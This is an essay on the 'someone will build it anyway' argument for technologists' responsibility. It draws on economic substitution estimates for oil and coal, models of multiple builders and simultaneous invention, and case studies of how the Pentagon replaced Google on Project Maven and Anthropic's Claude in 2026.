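# "Someone will build it anyway": the argument from demand and technologists' responsibility for AI

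## What does "someone will build it anyway" claim?

The argument from demand is the claim that because people want a technology, someone will build it regardless of what any one builder does. Engineers, executives and officials have made this argument about weapons, surveillance tools and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Some use it to explain why they take part in work that they or others think dangerous, and others to argue that laws against such work would fail.

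In 2023, for example, a US Senate subcommittee held hearings on how to oversee AI. Some experts had asked for a pause in AI development, but the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, answered, "I don't think it's going to happen," because the country was in a gold rush, with everybody trying to get to the gold and few law enforcers around. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) found the same assumption in much of the testimony. William Dally of the chip company NVIDIA told the senators that the "genie is already out of the bottle", since anyone can read the published algorithms and send the software anywhere in the world.

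Spelled out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. People want the technology.
2. Where there is demand, some supplier will meet it.
3. My abstaining therefore leaves the outcome unchanged.
4. What changes nothing is not mine to answer for.

The first three are predictions, and each can be true while the next is false. People want things that nobody can make, and a supplier may arrive late or offer something different. The fourth is a moral claim, which market data can't settle. Blumenthal only made predictions about what Congress could achieve and didn't excuse anyone.

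The easiest part of the argument to grant is that demand for AI exists. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the same subcommittee that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the mental work people do, would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, and called that value "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". He didn't explain at the hearing how he reached the figure, but few people doubt that buyers want AI. It is less clear that demand always exists before someone builds the product. *Technological or Media Determinism* (Chandler, 1995) quotes the historian Carroll Pursell, who thought many modern needs were themselves invented by an economy that stimulates consumption in order to sell. A company that has spent years persuading people to want its product has weak grounds for treating that demand as an outside force.

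The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who has taught ethics to mathematics students at Cambridge since 2016, questions the prediction that a supplier will appear. He warns his students that employers will say "If you don't do it, someone else will." In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, Chiodo (2026) replies that this is logically equivalent to "If no one else does it, you will", which is absurd. If an employer can't find anyone else to build a nuclear bomb, it doesn't follow that you will build it. Both sentences mean "somebody will do it", so the employer has assumed from the start that the job will get done. Chiodo thinks the employer can claim only that someone else *might* do it.

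The logical half of this reply is a little quick. Builders who use the argument usually mean a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if a given person or company had acted otherwise, and counterfactuals cannot safely be turned round in this way. "If the bus had broken down, Ann would still have got to work" may be true because Ann owns a bicycle, but it does not follow that if Ann had failed to get to work, the bus would have been running. The practical half still holds. Anyone who says that someone else would have done the job should give some evidence about who that is and whether they would have finished it. jodi7768, in *The inevitability fetish*, lists the usual candidates as another country, another firm or an unknown hacker. These are hardly interchangeable, since a rival firm with its own data centres can attempt things that a lone hacker cannot.

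The moral step needs a principle that people are responsible only for the difference they make. Philosophers disagree about this principle, which they have tested on cases where several people were each ready to do the same harm. Other accounts base responsibility on something else. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) grounds technologists' special responsibilities in their joint participation in a practice from which they benefit. If responsibility comes from taking part, the availability of a substitute does not obviously remove it.

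### Three uses that need different evidence

People use the argument for three purposes. Some use it to deny or reduce blame, saying "if I don't, someone else will". This is the replacement excuse, and it relies on replaceability, the degree to which others would do the same work if one builder stepped aside. Others treat replaceability as a reason to build, because someone else would do the work worse. This is the better-builder argument. The third use is the futility claim, that regulation or collective restraint can't work because the technology is inevitable. Blumenthal and Dally were both making futility claims.

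Suppose a company has an order for software that locates people by their phones, and an engineer there has doubts about writing it. The engineer then learns that a rival could deliver an identical program in the same month. This is the evidence required for the replacement excuse, but it defeats the better-builder argument, because the engineer protects nobody by writing a program that is no better than the rival's. If instead the rival's program would keep no record of who had searched for whom, and the engineer would build in such a record, the better-builder argument has the worse substitute it requires. The replacement excuse is then harder to defend, because the engineer's choice makes a difference.

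An engineer could still make both claims consistently if they were about different features. The engineer could say that the tracking would be the same whoever wrote it, and that only the record-keeping would be worse in someone else's hands. The engineer would then have to say which harms would have happened anyway and which ones they are there to prevent, and people who use the argument seldom go into that much detail.

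The futility claim needs different evidence. Suppose ten companies could write the program. Any one of them could be replaced by the other nine, so each can truthfully say that its own refusal would change nothing. A law that bound all ten might still end the supply, depending on foreign sellers and enforcement. That each company is replaceable isn't evidence about either. It is a fallacy of composition to conclude that all the builders together cannot stop the program because no single builder can.

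In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2024), the philosopher Nir Eisikovits comes close to this point when discussing AI weapons. He grants that the argument has real force in national security, because if China and Russia are developing autonomous weapons, the United States has a strong reason not to fall behind. He objects that people who reason this way neglect the possibility of agreeing limits with those adversaries. That seems right, but it is compatible with the prediction that others will build the weapons if one country alone holds back. His other example, that school districts began to ban smartphones after Americans had come to see them as a fact of life, is weaker here. The bans changed where pupils could use phones but did not stop manufacturers from making them.

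### What "the same outcome" can hide

Much of the argument's force comes from describing the outcome loosely. "The tool will exist either way" may be true and still leave open:

- when it arrives;
- how well it works;
- how many people use it, or have it used on them;
- what it costs the buyer;
- which safeguards come with it;
- who controls it, and whom they answer to.

Timing is the item builders most often dismiss. The replacement lag is the time between one builder's refusal and another's delivery of an equivalent product, and Chiodo argues that a long enough lag can be as good as prevention. An attacker can exploit a software flaw only until someone repairs it. A method of collecting data may be legal only until a certain date. The target of a surveillance operation may stop mattering, or new management may no longer want the operation.

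In an invented case, a surveillance tool would wrong 1,000 people a year for ten years, until a law already on the books ends its use. If one company refuses to build it, there is a 90% chance that a rival delivers an equal tool six months late, and a 10% chance that nobody does. The company could truthfully say that someone else will almost certainly build the tool, but its refusal would still spare an average of 0.1 × 10,000 + 0.9 × 500 = 1,450 people. If there is no such law, and the tool would run for ten years from whenever it arrived, the delay only postpones the harm and the figure drops to 1,000. The value of a delay therefore depends on whether anything will change in the meantime.

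Chiodo expects long lags in mathematical work, because there are few mathematicians and a new team that inherits undocumented code, with nobody from the old team to explain it, may find the job close to impossible. This argument depends on scarcity, so it weakens as AI systems learn to do the same specialist work. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul expected much shorter lags. In *The Technological System*, Ellul (1977) held that technicians everywhere work on the same problems with the same equipment, so discoveries appear in several places only months apart, and any advanced country can do by itself what another has done. Yet he separated discovery from realisation, which takes huge investments, and he thought the American lead in computers might prove decisive. Chandler notes that many writers cite simultaneous invention in favour of inevitability. On Ellul's account, though, it is better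 evidence about ideas than about the finished products that buyers need.

A worse substitute can also count either for or against refusing. Chiodo treats a less accurate replacement as one of the things that make refusal effective, because the harmful project goes badly. In the better-builder argument, the same inaccuracy is a reason to stay. For the phone-tracking program, the effect of refusing depends on how the rival's version fails, not just on whether it is worse. If that version finds fewer of the journalists its buyer is hunting, refusal has helped those journalists, but if it sends the police to the wrong houses, refusal may have made things worse.

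### The technological imperative and the pull of demand

In the 1960s and 1970s, critics of technology used the term "technological imperative" for the belief that people cannot refuse what technology makes possible. The Canadian thinkers Marshall McLuhan and George Grant both attacked this belief in the 1960s, summing it up as "if it can be done, it must be done". It is unclear which of them used the phrase first, according to *If it can be done, it must be done* (2019), on the site McLuhan's New Sciences. The physicist Dennis Gabor wrote in the same spirit of "compulsive innovation" and "growth addiction", phrases quoted by a contributor to The New York Review of Books. Ellul treated the formula as a law of technological society. He thought exceptions, such as the American decision to give up the supersonic airliner, were very rare.

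Chandler, drawing on a 1968 work by Hasan Ozbekhan, separates three meanings of "must" here: people *ought* to do whatever is technically possible, they *need* to do it for their systems to run, or they inevitably *will* do it. Only the third is the kind of prediction used in the argument from demand.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) started from the second meaning in *Autonomous Technology*. He argued that a technology works only if people rearrange its surroundings to suit it, so a society that has chosen the car must also provide fuel, repair shops and highways. This need involves no occult force, in his view, but it also becomes a moral standard, which brings back the "ought". Once daily life runs on electricity, anyone who objects to the power stations it requires seems malicious, stupid or mad. Winner's doctrine is more modest than Ellul's and easier to believe.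 It is also conditional, because the requirements follow once somebody has made the original choice, and it doesn't imply that anybody had to make that choice. It helps explain where some demand comes from. People who adopt one technology start to want the others it depends on, and the builders of those can then point to demand that the first technology's builder created.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the myth of inevitability a "tranquilizer of the conscience" because it takes responsibility off the shoulders of everyone who truly believes it. He complained that even highly placed managers presented themselves as innocent victims of a technology they did not pretend to understand. According to Just Tech's summary, the book centres on a distinction between deciding, which is computation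 that a programmer can hand to a machine, and choosing, which takes human judgment. On those terms, an engineer who concludes that the technology will be built anyway has made a forecast and still has to choose what to do. Weizenbaum's remark explains why the belief is soothing, but it does not show that the forecast is wrong.

Most of these writers were arguing about technological determinism, the doctrine that technology follows its own path and society adapts to it. The argument from demand names a different cause. In the economists' terms that Chandler uses, determinism is a technology-push theory, while a demand-pull theory holds that technology is developed because buyers want it. Ellul firmly held the push view. He denied that profit or national defence drives technical progress, and regarded both as justifications that people supply afterwards. One of his examples was French television,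 where customers had to adapt to the technology. Many households owned sets built for the old 819-line standard, but colour broadcasts used 625 lines, so the owners would have to give up their sets.

The two doctrines often lead to the same forecast, but different evidence would count against them. The argument from demand implies that work on a weapon would slow or stop if its buyers lost interest or a law stopped them from paying for it. Ellul would have expected little pause. When governments cut budgets for space and nuclear research around 1970, he predicted that the effort would continue in another field.

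This is also why the usual scholarly objection to determinism misses the argument from demand. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) points out that academic specialists mostly hold that societies shape their technologies, while politicians and engineers still talk about AI as a force acting on society from outside. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) likewise finds that many leading proponents of AI treat AGI as inevitable. The specialists may well be right against Ellul, but buyers, investors and rival governments are social forces too, and Blumenthal's gold rush depends on people wanting gold. Answering him requires looking at who is paying, who else could supply them and how long that would take.

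## When does demand bring forth another builder?

When one supplier leaves a market, economists use two elasticities to estimate how much of the lost supply its rivals will replace. The price elasticity of demand, e_d, is the percentage change in purchases when the price rises by 1%. It is negative because buyers purchase less. The elasticity of rival supply, e_s, is the percentage by which rivals raise their output after the same price rise.

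Suppose a market sells 1,000 units a year and one supplier withdraws 10 of them, or 1%. Buyers compete for what is left, so the price rises until the rivals' extra output and the buyers' cutbacks together cover the missing 10 units. If e_d is −0.4 and e_s is 0.6, a price rise of 1% is enough: rivals sell 6 more units and buyers do without 4. More generally, each 1% of supply withdrawn raises the price by 1 / (|e_d| + e_s) percent, and buyers cut their purchases by |e_d| times that. The share of the withdrawn supply that nobody replaces is therefore

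|e_d| / (|e_d| + e_s)

or 40% in this example.

Rivals replace everything only in two extreme cases. In the first, demand is wholly inelastic (|e_d| = 0), so buyers will pay any price rather than go without. In the second, rival supply is perfectly elastic, so rivals can sell any extra amount at today's price. The formula doesn't include the total size of demand, and even a huge market can have price-sensitive buyers and rivals already working at capacity.

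### Oil and coal

American officials reviewing drilling and mining projects have long assumed that if one producer leaves a barrel of oil in the ground, another will produce it. This assumption, known as perfect substitution, is a version of the argument from demand. In *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) derived the formula above for the world oil market and collected published elasticities to put into it. The 21 demand estimates averaged −0.33 and the nine supply estimates averaged 0.42, which implies that rivals replace about 56% of a withdrawn barrel. Pairing the extremes of the two lists gives a range of 32% to 82%, well below the 100% that perfect substitution assumes.

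These figures come from models, because nobody can trace the extra half-barrel that another field pumps when a well in New Mexico closes. The estimates assume that the withdrawn oil would have been profitable at the current price, since closing a well that was about to shut anyway changes nothing. They also use long-run elasticities, because neither drivers nor oil companies can adjust much over a few months.

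Prest and colleagues also asked what kind of oil would fill the gap. A barrel from the Canadian oil sands causes about 650 kilograms of greenhouse gas emissions from well to exhaust pipe, against a world average of 520. Withdrawing that barrel cuts emissions by about 350 kilograms if average fields make up the shortfall, and by about 280 if other oil sands do. Withdrawal could in principle raise emissions if the substitute were dirty enough, but emissions fell in nearly 99% of their 1.53 million simulations.

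Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute reached similar results with a simpler method. Their best-known case was Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline for oil from the Canadian oil sands. They told Davis (2014), in *Keystone XL, global oil supplies, and climate implications of fossil fuel infrastructure*, that each extra barrel produced would raise world consumption by about 0.6 barrels. They could not say how many extra barrels the pipeline would lead to, so their estimate of its effect ranged from almost nothing to 110 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year.

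*U.S. again overlooks top CO2 impact of expanding oil supply* (Erickson, 2016) found that a government review had made substitution look nearly perfect by counting only American oil consumption. The offshore drilling agency expected new leases to yield 8.3 billion barrels. Americans would import 7.5 billion fewer barrels and other domestic producers would pump 330 million fewer, so American consumption would rise by only about 450 million. The agency concluded that the leases made no real difference to emissions from burning oil. But the 7.5 billion barrels that Americans no longer imported would still be on the world market, where they would lower the price for everyone else. Erickson put the agency's elasticities for the rest of the world, 0.45 and −0.4, into the formula and reported about 4 billion barrels of added consumption abroad, though the arithmetic gives 3.5 billion.

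How much of the lost supply rivals replace also depends on conditions elsewhere, including what other governments do. The Stockholm Environment Institute's *Opening public lands and waters to fossil fuel extraction* (2018) estimated that ending new and renewed leases on US public lands and waters would cut carbon dioxide emissions by 280 million tons a year by 2030. An earlier study by the same two researchers, described in the Stockholm Environment Institute's *Phasing out U.S. federal fossil fuel leases could yield real climate benefits*, found that the saving in 2030 could be as small as 4 million tons if governments did little else about climate change, because other sources would offset most of the lost production. In a world with shrinking fossil fuel supplies and plenty of cheap renewable energy, the saving could reach 210 million tons.

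Courts have had to decide whether officials may simply assume full replacement. The leading American ruling is *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), from the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Bureau, which leases federal land for mining, had approved four coal leases in Wyoming's Powder River Basin that would extend the life of two mines, which produced about a fifth of the country's coal. The Bureau said that refusing the leases would not lower national emissions, because other mines would supply the coal.

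The judges rejected this on two grounds. The Bureau had no evidence that other mines could supply another 230 million tons a year at a comparable price. The judges also called the assumption "irrational" because it contradicted basic supply and demand. The Bureau expected the replacement coal to cost more, and a forecast it relied on showed that Americans would burn 16% less coal in 2030 if delivered prices were 52% higher. On appeal, Wyoming made a stronger argument, that the replacement coal would come from the same basin at the same cost. Rival supply would then be perfectly elastic, and the prediction might have stood if there had been evidence for this. But the Bureau had never made that claim, and had written as if the replacement would come from elsewhere.

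The judges required evidence for the claim that refusing the leases would make no difference, but they did not estimate how much coal others would have supplied. They also left the leases in force, with mining already under way on three of the four, so the ruling did less for the climate than it might seem.

American courts may now require less of agencies. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled for the backers of an 88-mile railway in Utah. *NEPA Narrowed* (Dobkin, 2025) traces the case to a dispute over the extra oil and gas production the line would bring. According to Columbia Law School, the decision means judges should defer more to agencies, which need not analyse the effects of separate projects they don't regulate. ELR's *In the Courts* reports a later case in which judges accepted a regulator's assumption that a gas turbine would go ahead even without the pipeline meant to supply it.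 That assumption concerned one identified turbine, so it is easier to check than an assumption about an unspecified supply of other coal.

A Dutch court has treated reselling oil and gas differently from investing in new fields. In 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal declined to order Shell to cut the emissions from the fuel it sells by a set percentage. One reason, according to Stibbe's *No reduction order for Shell on appeal*, was that Shell could comply by ceasing to resell oil and gas, and other traders would take over the business. The judges suggested, however, that a ban on investment in new oil and gas fields might be allowable, because new fields lock in future production. The distinction makes economic sense because another trader can take over a resale contract quickly, while a new field needs a licence, capital and years of work. By October 2026 the case had reached the Dutch Supreme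 Court (Donovan, 2026, *Big Oil on Trial*).

In November 2026, Norway's Supreme Court went further than the Tenth Circuit and invalidated the government's approvals of three North Sea oil and gas fields. It held that the government had acted unlawfully in approving them without considering the emissions from burning their oil and gas abroad, according to Drugmand (2026), in *Norway's Top Court Invalidates Approvals Of Offshore Oil Fields*.

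### Where software departs from the formula

The formula suits oil because one barrel can usually replace another and producers must turn to costlier fields to pump more. Software differs in both respects.

A rival that already has an equivalent program can copy it for another customer at almost no cost. Its supply is therefore close to perfectly elastic, and a company that leaves a crowded software market should expect rivals to replace nearly everything it supplied. Large AI models are an intermediate case because each additional user takes up computing capacity.

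If no rival has an equivalent program, somebody must first pay to develop one. That is a yes-or-no decision, so a formula for small changes in quantity can't describe it. Suppose development costs $200 million and the whole market would bring in $250 million above running costs. A single supplier makes $50 million. Two suppliers who split the market would each take in $125 million and lose $75 million, so the second stays out. If the first supplier left, there would be room for another company, which might replace it completely after a few years of development. The absence of rivals therefore doesn't show that a supplier is irreplaceable. But if any newcomer had to spend $300 million because it lacked the first company's staff and data, it would lose $50 million, so nobody would enter.

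With fixed costs like these, the size of demand matters. If AGI were worth anything like the $14 quadrillion that Stuart Russell mentioned to the Senate, almost any development cost would be worth paying. A second builder would then easily find customers, but it might struggle to find investors, chips and people who know how to do the work.

The effect of a supplier leaving is also harder to predict in a market with only two or three, because another may raise its prices instead of its output, or decide to leave too. A product that nobody has sold yet has no price history from which to estimate elasticities, so a forecast of replacement has to rely on the costs and progress of particular rivals.

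### Counting the other possible builders

Sometimes there are many possible builders and nobody knows which of them will act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model a group in which any member can take some step alone. All of them mean well, and the step is in fact harmful, but each judges its value with some random error and acts if it looks beneficial. If each of n actors has a probability p of making this mistake, and their errors are independent, all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

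1 − (1 − p)^n

Bostrom and colleagues use the term "unilateralist's curse" for the tendency of a harmful step to be taken too often when any one of several actors can take it alone. If the harm is as large as one standard deviation of the actors' errors in judging the step's value, each actor has a probability p of about 16% of mistaking the step for a beneficial one and taking it. With four actors, the chance that at least one takes it is about 50%. The same calculation applies to actors who build for profit, provided each has some probability p of building.

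If 20 actors each independently have a 5% chance of building, the chance that at least one does is 64%, and removing one actor lowers it only to 62%. With three actors at 50% each, removing one lowers it from 88% to 75%. A regulator who could remove one actor would usually lower the chance more in a small field like the second.

A company that has already decided to build should treat its own probability of building as close to 100%, so its refusal has a substantial effect. Refusing lowers the chance that the technology appears from about 100% to 62% if the company is one of the 20, and to 75% if it is one of the three.

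The chance that someone will build it also depends on the period considered. Five actors who each have a 2% chance of building in any given year have a combined chance of about 10% in the first year and 64% over ten years if nothing changes. So a builder who says "someone will build it eventually" is making a much weaker claim than one who expects a rival next year. Rules that apply to everyone can lower the overall chance more than one actor's withdrawal. If a law or a professional norm halved each of the 20 actors' chances from 5% to 2.5%, the overall chance would fall from 64% to 40%.

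All these figures depend on possible builders deciding independently, and often they don't, because they read the same research, seek money from the same investors and watch one another. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, one of the examples Bostrom and colleagues give, realised in 1939 that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and a huge explosion. He rightly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and at first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out he changed his mind, because he feared that the Germans were working on a bomb. The war gave other physicists the same reason at the same time, so their decisions were hardly independent.

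Shared influences of this kind lower the overall chance that someone builds, because actors with the same doubts tend to hold back together. If 20 actors each have a 5% chance of building, the chance that at least one builds is 64% when they decide independently, but only 5% when they always decide alike. But shared influences also make anyone who does want to build easier to replace, because whatever persuaded that builder has probably persuaded others. Actors may also respond directly to each other's choices, as they do in a race, and then p changes when one of them drops out.

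The unilateralist's curse has a less discussed opposite, in which a project needs several parties to agree and any one of them can stop it by refusing. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a treaty that takes effect only if all its signatories ratify it. If a technology depended on five suppliers with no substitutes, each independently 90% likely to cooperate, it would have only a 59% chance of going ahead. A long list of possible builders is therefore weak evidence that a technology is inevitable if they all need the same scarce component.

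### Discoveries made twice

Simultaneous invention looks like more direct evidence that someone else would have done the work. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed their papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas thought that inventions became more or less inevitable once a culture had the necessary parts and knowledge. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He thought that many discoveries that seem to have been made by one person were also being pursued by other people, who stopped when they saw the result in print.

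Merton had studied 264 multiple discoveries with Elinor Barber, 179 of them made by two people and 51 by three. The historian Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 that chance could produce nearly the same pattern. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, about 184 apples will have two hands on them, 61 will have three, 368 will have only one, and another 368 will have none. If discovery works at all like this, multiples are common, but more than a third of the discoveries within reach go unmade in any one round. A list of multiples can't include unmade discoveries or show how often a sole discoverer's absence would have mattered.

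The comparison is crude, since scientists aren't blindfolded and they crowd around promising problems. This makes replacement more likely in fashionable fields, and AI is extremely fashionable. Even there, Ellul's distinction between discovering something and paying to develop it applies.

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism he called military–economic adaptationism, which doesn't depend on discoverers. Societies can adopt many different technologies and ways of organising themselves, but those whose choices leave them poorer or weaker tend to lose wars and markets to rivals, or copy their rivals to avoid losing. In the long run, technologies that bring wealth and military power spread, even if most people would have preferred to live without them. Dafoe presented this as a claim about large scales, so someone who studies a single technology up close may still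 find plenty of room for choice.

Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* offers some evidence for this kind of pressure. It argues that countries adopt new technology faster when competition among states is stronger, because their leaders fear attack or coercion. It also notes that states overwhelmingly use technology invented abroad, so its evidence is about how technologies spread once they exist and bears less on whether a second inventor would have appeared if the first had held back.

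criticalmaas, in *No True Scotland*, offers evidence on the other side, a collection of premodern societies whose technologies diverged in surprising ways. The essay concludes that more paths of development were viable than people usually assume, while taking seriously the objection that such cases may tell us little about the modern era. I would give that objection some weight.

 Dafoe's mechanism needs contact and competition, and many premodern societies had little of either with one another.

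Dafoe's mechanism is a serious reason to expect other builders of weapons and general-purpose AI, which could bring both wealth and power. It is a much weaker reason to expect other builders of a product that makes no country richer or stronger. It also doesn't predict timing, so a company can't use it to judge whether a rival will arrive in six months or in sixty years.

### Demand that came after the product

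The argument from demand also assumes that demand sets builders to work. In the 1960s and 1970s, several studies of industrial innovation seemed to confirm this. Sumner Myers and Donald Marquis, for example, examined 567 innovations and traced about three quarters of them to some recognised demand. In 1979 the economists David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg reviewed these studies and found that they had defined demand too broadly. In economics, demand is a relation between price and the quantity people will buy, but the studies had often counted any need that an innovation met, including a manufacturer's wish to cut its production costs.

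Human needs in this loose sense are practically unlimited, and most go unmet for a very long time. People wanted cures for infections for thousands of years before anyone could supply antibiotics. A need therefore can't explain why an innovation appeared when it did, or why so many others never appeared. Mowery and Rosenberg thought successful innovation required both a market and the technical means to serve it. On their account, demand isn't enough to predict that someone else will build a technology, because the technical means must also be available.

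With the office copier, even the market was hard to foresee. Chester Carlson invented a dry copying process in 1938, and over the next few years more than twenty companies, including IBM, turned it down. A small firm called Haloid, later renamed Xerox, eventually took it up and launched its 914 copier in 1959. IBM had considered making the machine, but its consultants forecast a market of about 5,000 units at most. Offices leased far more than that, because once copying was easy they found many more things to copy.

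A rival's entry after a pioneer succeeds is poor evidence that the rival would have entered without that success. When IBM brought out its own copier in 1970, the large market and powerful second supplier made the copier look like a product that someone was bound to build. But IBM had passed up the chance earlier, before Xerox created most of the evidence of demand that made the market worth entering.

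## Who took over when companies refused military AI work?

American AI companies have twice refused the US Department of Defense something it wanted. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a contract for analysing drone footage. In 2026 Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude AI models for two purposes. The Pentagon found other suppliers both times, as proponents of the argument from demand would have predicted. It is less obvious how long that took and how closely the substitutes matched what the Pentagon had lost.

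### Project Maven, 2018–2020

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to label buildings and other objects in drone video, which helps analysts pick out targets. Google began work on it in late 2017 and kept quiet about it until The Intercept and Gizmodo reported it in March 2018. Nearly 4,000 employees signed a petition against the contract, and several resigned. Google told its staff the contract was worth only $9 million, but leaked messages showed executives thought it could grow to $250 million a year. On 1 June 2018, Google announced it would let the contract expire in March 2019.

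Google's withdrawal was slow and incomplete. It worked on Maven for the remaining nine months and helped the Pentagon arrange the handover. In early 2019 Kent Walker, a senior vice president, told employees by email that another technology company, which he didn't name, would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service.

The three known successors are Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir. Data Center Dynamics reported that Microsoft started the work in 2019 and earned about $30 million, and that Amazon's cloud business started in 2020 and earned about $20 million. Jack Poulson, who had left Google over its plans for a Chinese search engine, found the Microsoft and Amazon contracts. Palantir sells data-analysis software to police forces, immigration agencies and armies. The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) reports that an unnamed source told Business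 Insider in December 2019 that the company was building AI to analyse drone video for the Pentagon.

Google was therefore replaced quickly. Palantir was at work within nine months of the end of Google's contract, and Microsoft may have started before Google finished. None of these reports mentions an interruption or a drop in quality, but that is weak evidence that neither occurred, because the programme was secretive and neither the Pentagon nor its new suppliers had reason to publicise a bad handover. The successors' $50 million doesn't measure the cost of replacing Google, since their contracts may have covered different work.

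The refusal changed who held the work. Maven has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that combines many kinds of military data. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" of the military's other data systems. Google's executives had once seen Maven as a way into larger defence contracts. Nobody can tell from the handover alone whether a company whose staff rebelled over image recognition would have resisted some of this expansion or got used to it.

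### Google's change of mind

After Maven, Google published AI principles in which it promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violate internationally accepted norms. It removed the promise in February 2025. By the spring of 2026 it had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", as Nolan (2026) describes in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Nearly 600 employees signed a protest letter, and the number later rose to about 1,000. This time management didn't give way and told staff that Google "proudly" works with the military.

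Google, which had refused military AI work in 2018, was thus now available to replace other companies that refused, and on permissive terms. Its agreement includes a statement that its technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this statement places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI added that if a safety filter blocks something lawful that the government wants to do, Google has to remove the filter. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI unit, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called it "shameful".

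Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, noted that the company could now say it was hardly the only one to accept such terms. She also said that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise, and that layoffs across the industry had weakened them further. The military's demand had been there all along, but if she is right, Google became a willing supplier partly because its staff had lost power within the company.

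### Anthropic's two exceptions

By early 2026 the Pentagon relied heavily on Claude. Anthropic had been the first AI company to meet the security requirements for classified networks, in late 2024, and Claude was still the only large language model publicly known to be running on them, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Military staff used it mainly to turn large amounts of raw information into readable intelligence. It was not connected to systems that fire weapons.

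Anthropic's contract terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this sequence of events from a later court opinion.

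The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the government had never before applied that label to an American company. Anthropic lost a $200 million contract. Hours later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced an agreement to put its models on the classified systems. By early May Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI had all accepted similar terms.

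There is some dispute about whether OpenAI gave the Pentagon what Anthropic had refused. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agreement contained the same two limits. But OpenAI had also agreed to allow use for "any lawful purpose", and Kahn found it unclear how both could be true. The contract may only have restated existing law and military policy. OpenAI replied that it had more safeguards than Anthropic, because it kept full control of its safety software, ran the models in the cloud and had security-cleared staff involved. It also named a third prohibited use, high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems.

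The difference matters most for surveillance. Government agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and use AI to combine it. Legal experts told Nolan that in practice this can amount to mass surveillance of Americans. A contract that forbids only unlawful surveillance would permit it. After protests from staff and customers, Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Scientific American reported that OpenAI then added the kind of surveillance limits Anthropic had wanted. Bullock thought the resulting contract, unlike Google's, seemed to guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, but he warned that unpublished clauses might undermine the guarantee.

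So the substitutes came with different safeguards. Anthropic's limits were explicit, OpenAI's were partial and hard to check, and Google's were weaker still on the available evidence. Anthropic's refusal probably had some influence on OpenAI's terms, because it turned two contract clauses into a public controversy. Without that controversy, few of OpenAI's customers would have known there was anything to protest.

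### How long Claude stayed in use

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models". Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, expected the rest of the switch to be slow because any new model would need security approval and staff would have to learn its faults. The order of 6 March allowed 180 days for the removal, until 2 September.

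Days after the ban, Capital Brief cited Washington Post sources who said that Claude was still a key part of the American campaign in Iran, where the Maven Smart System was helping to choose and rank targets. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok did not join Gemini on GenAI.mil, the military's general AI portal, until 31 August.

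On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago". The BBC reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's story, adds that the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but ran late because so many systems contained Claude. The Pentagon had a new contract within about a day of the refusal and a full replacement after about seven months.

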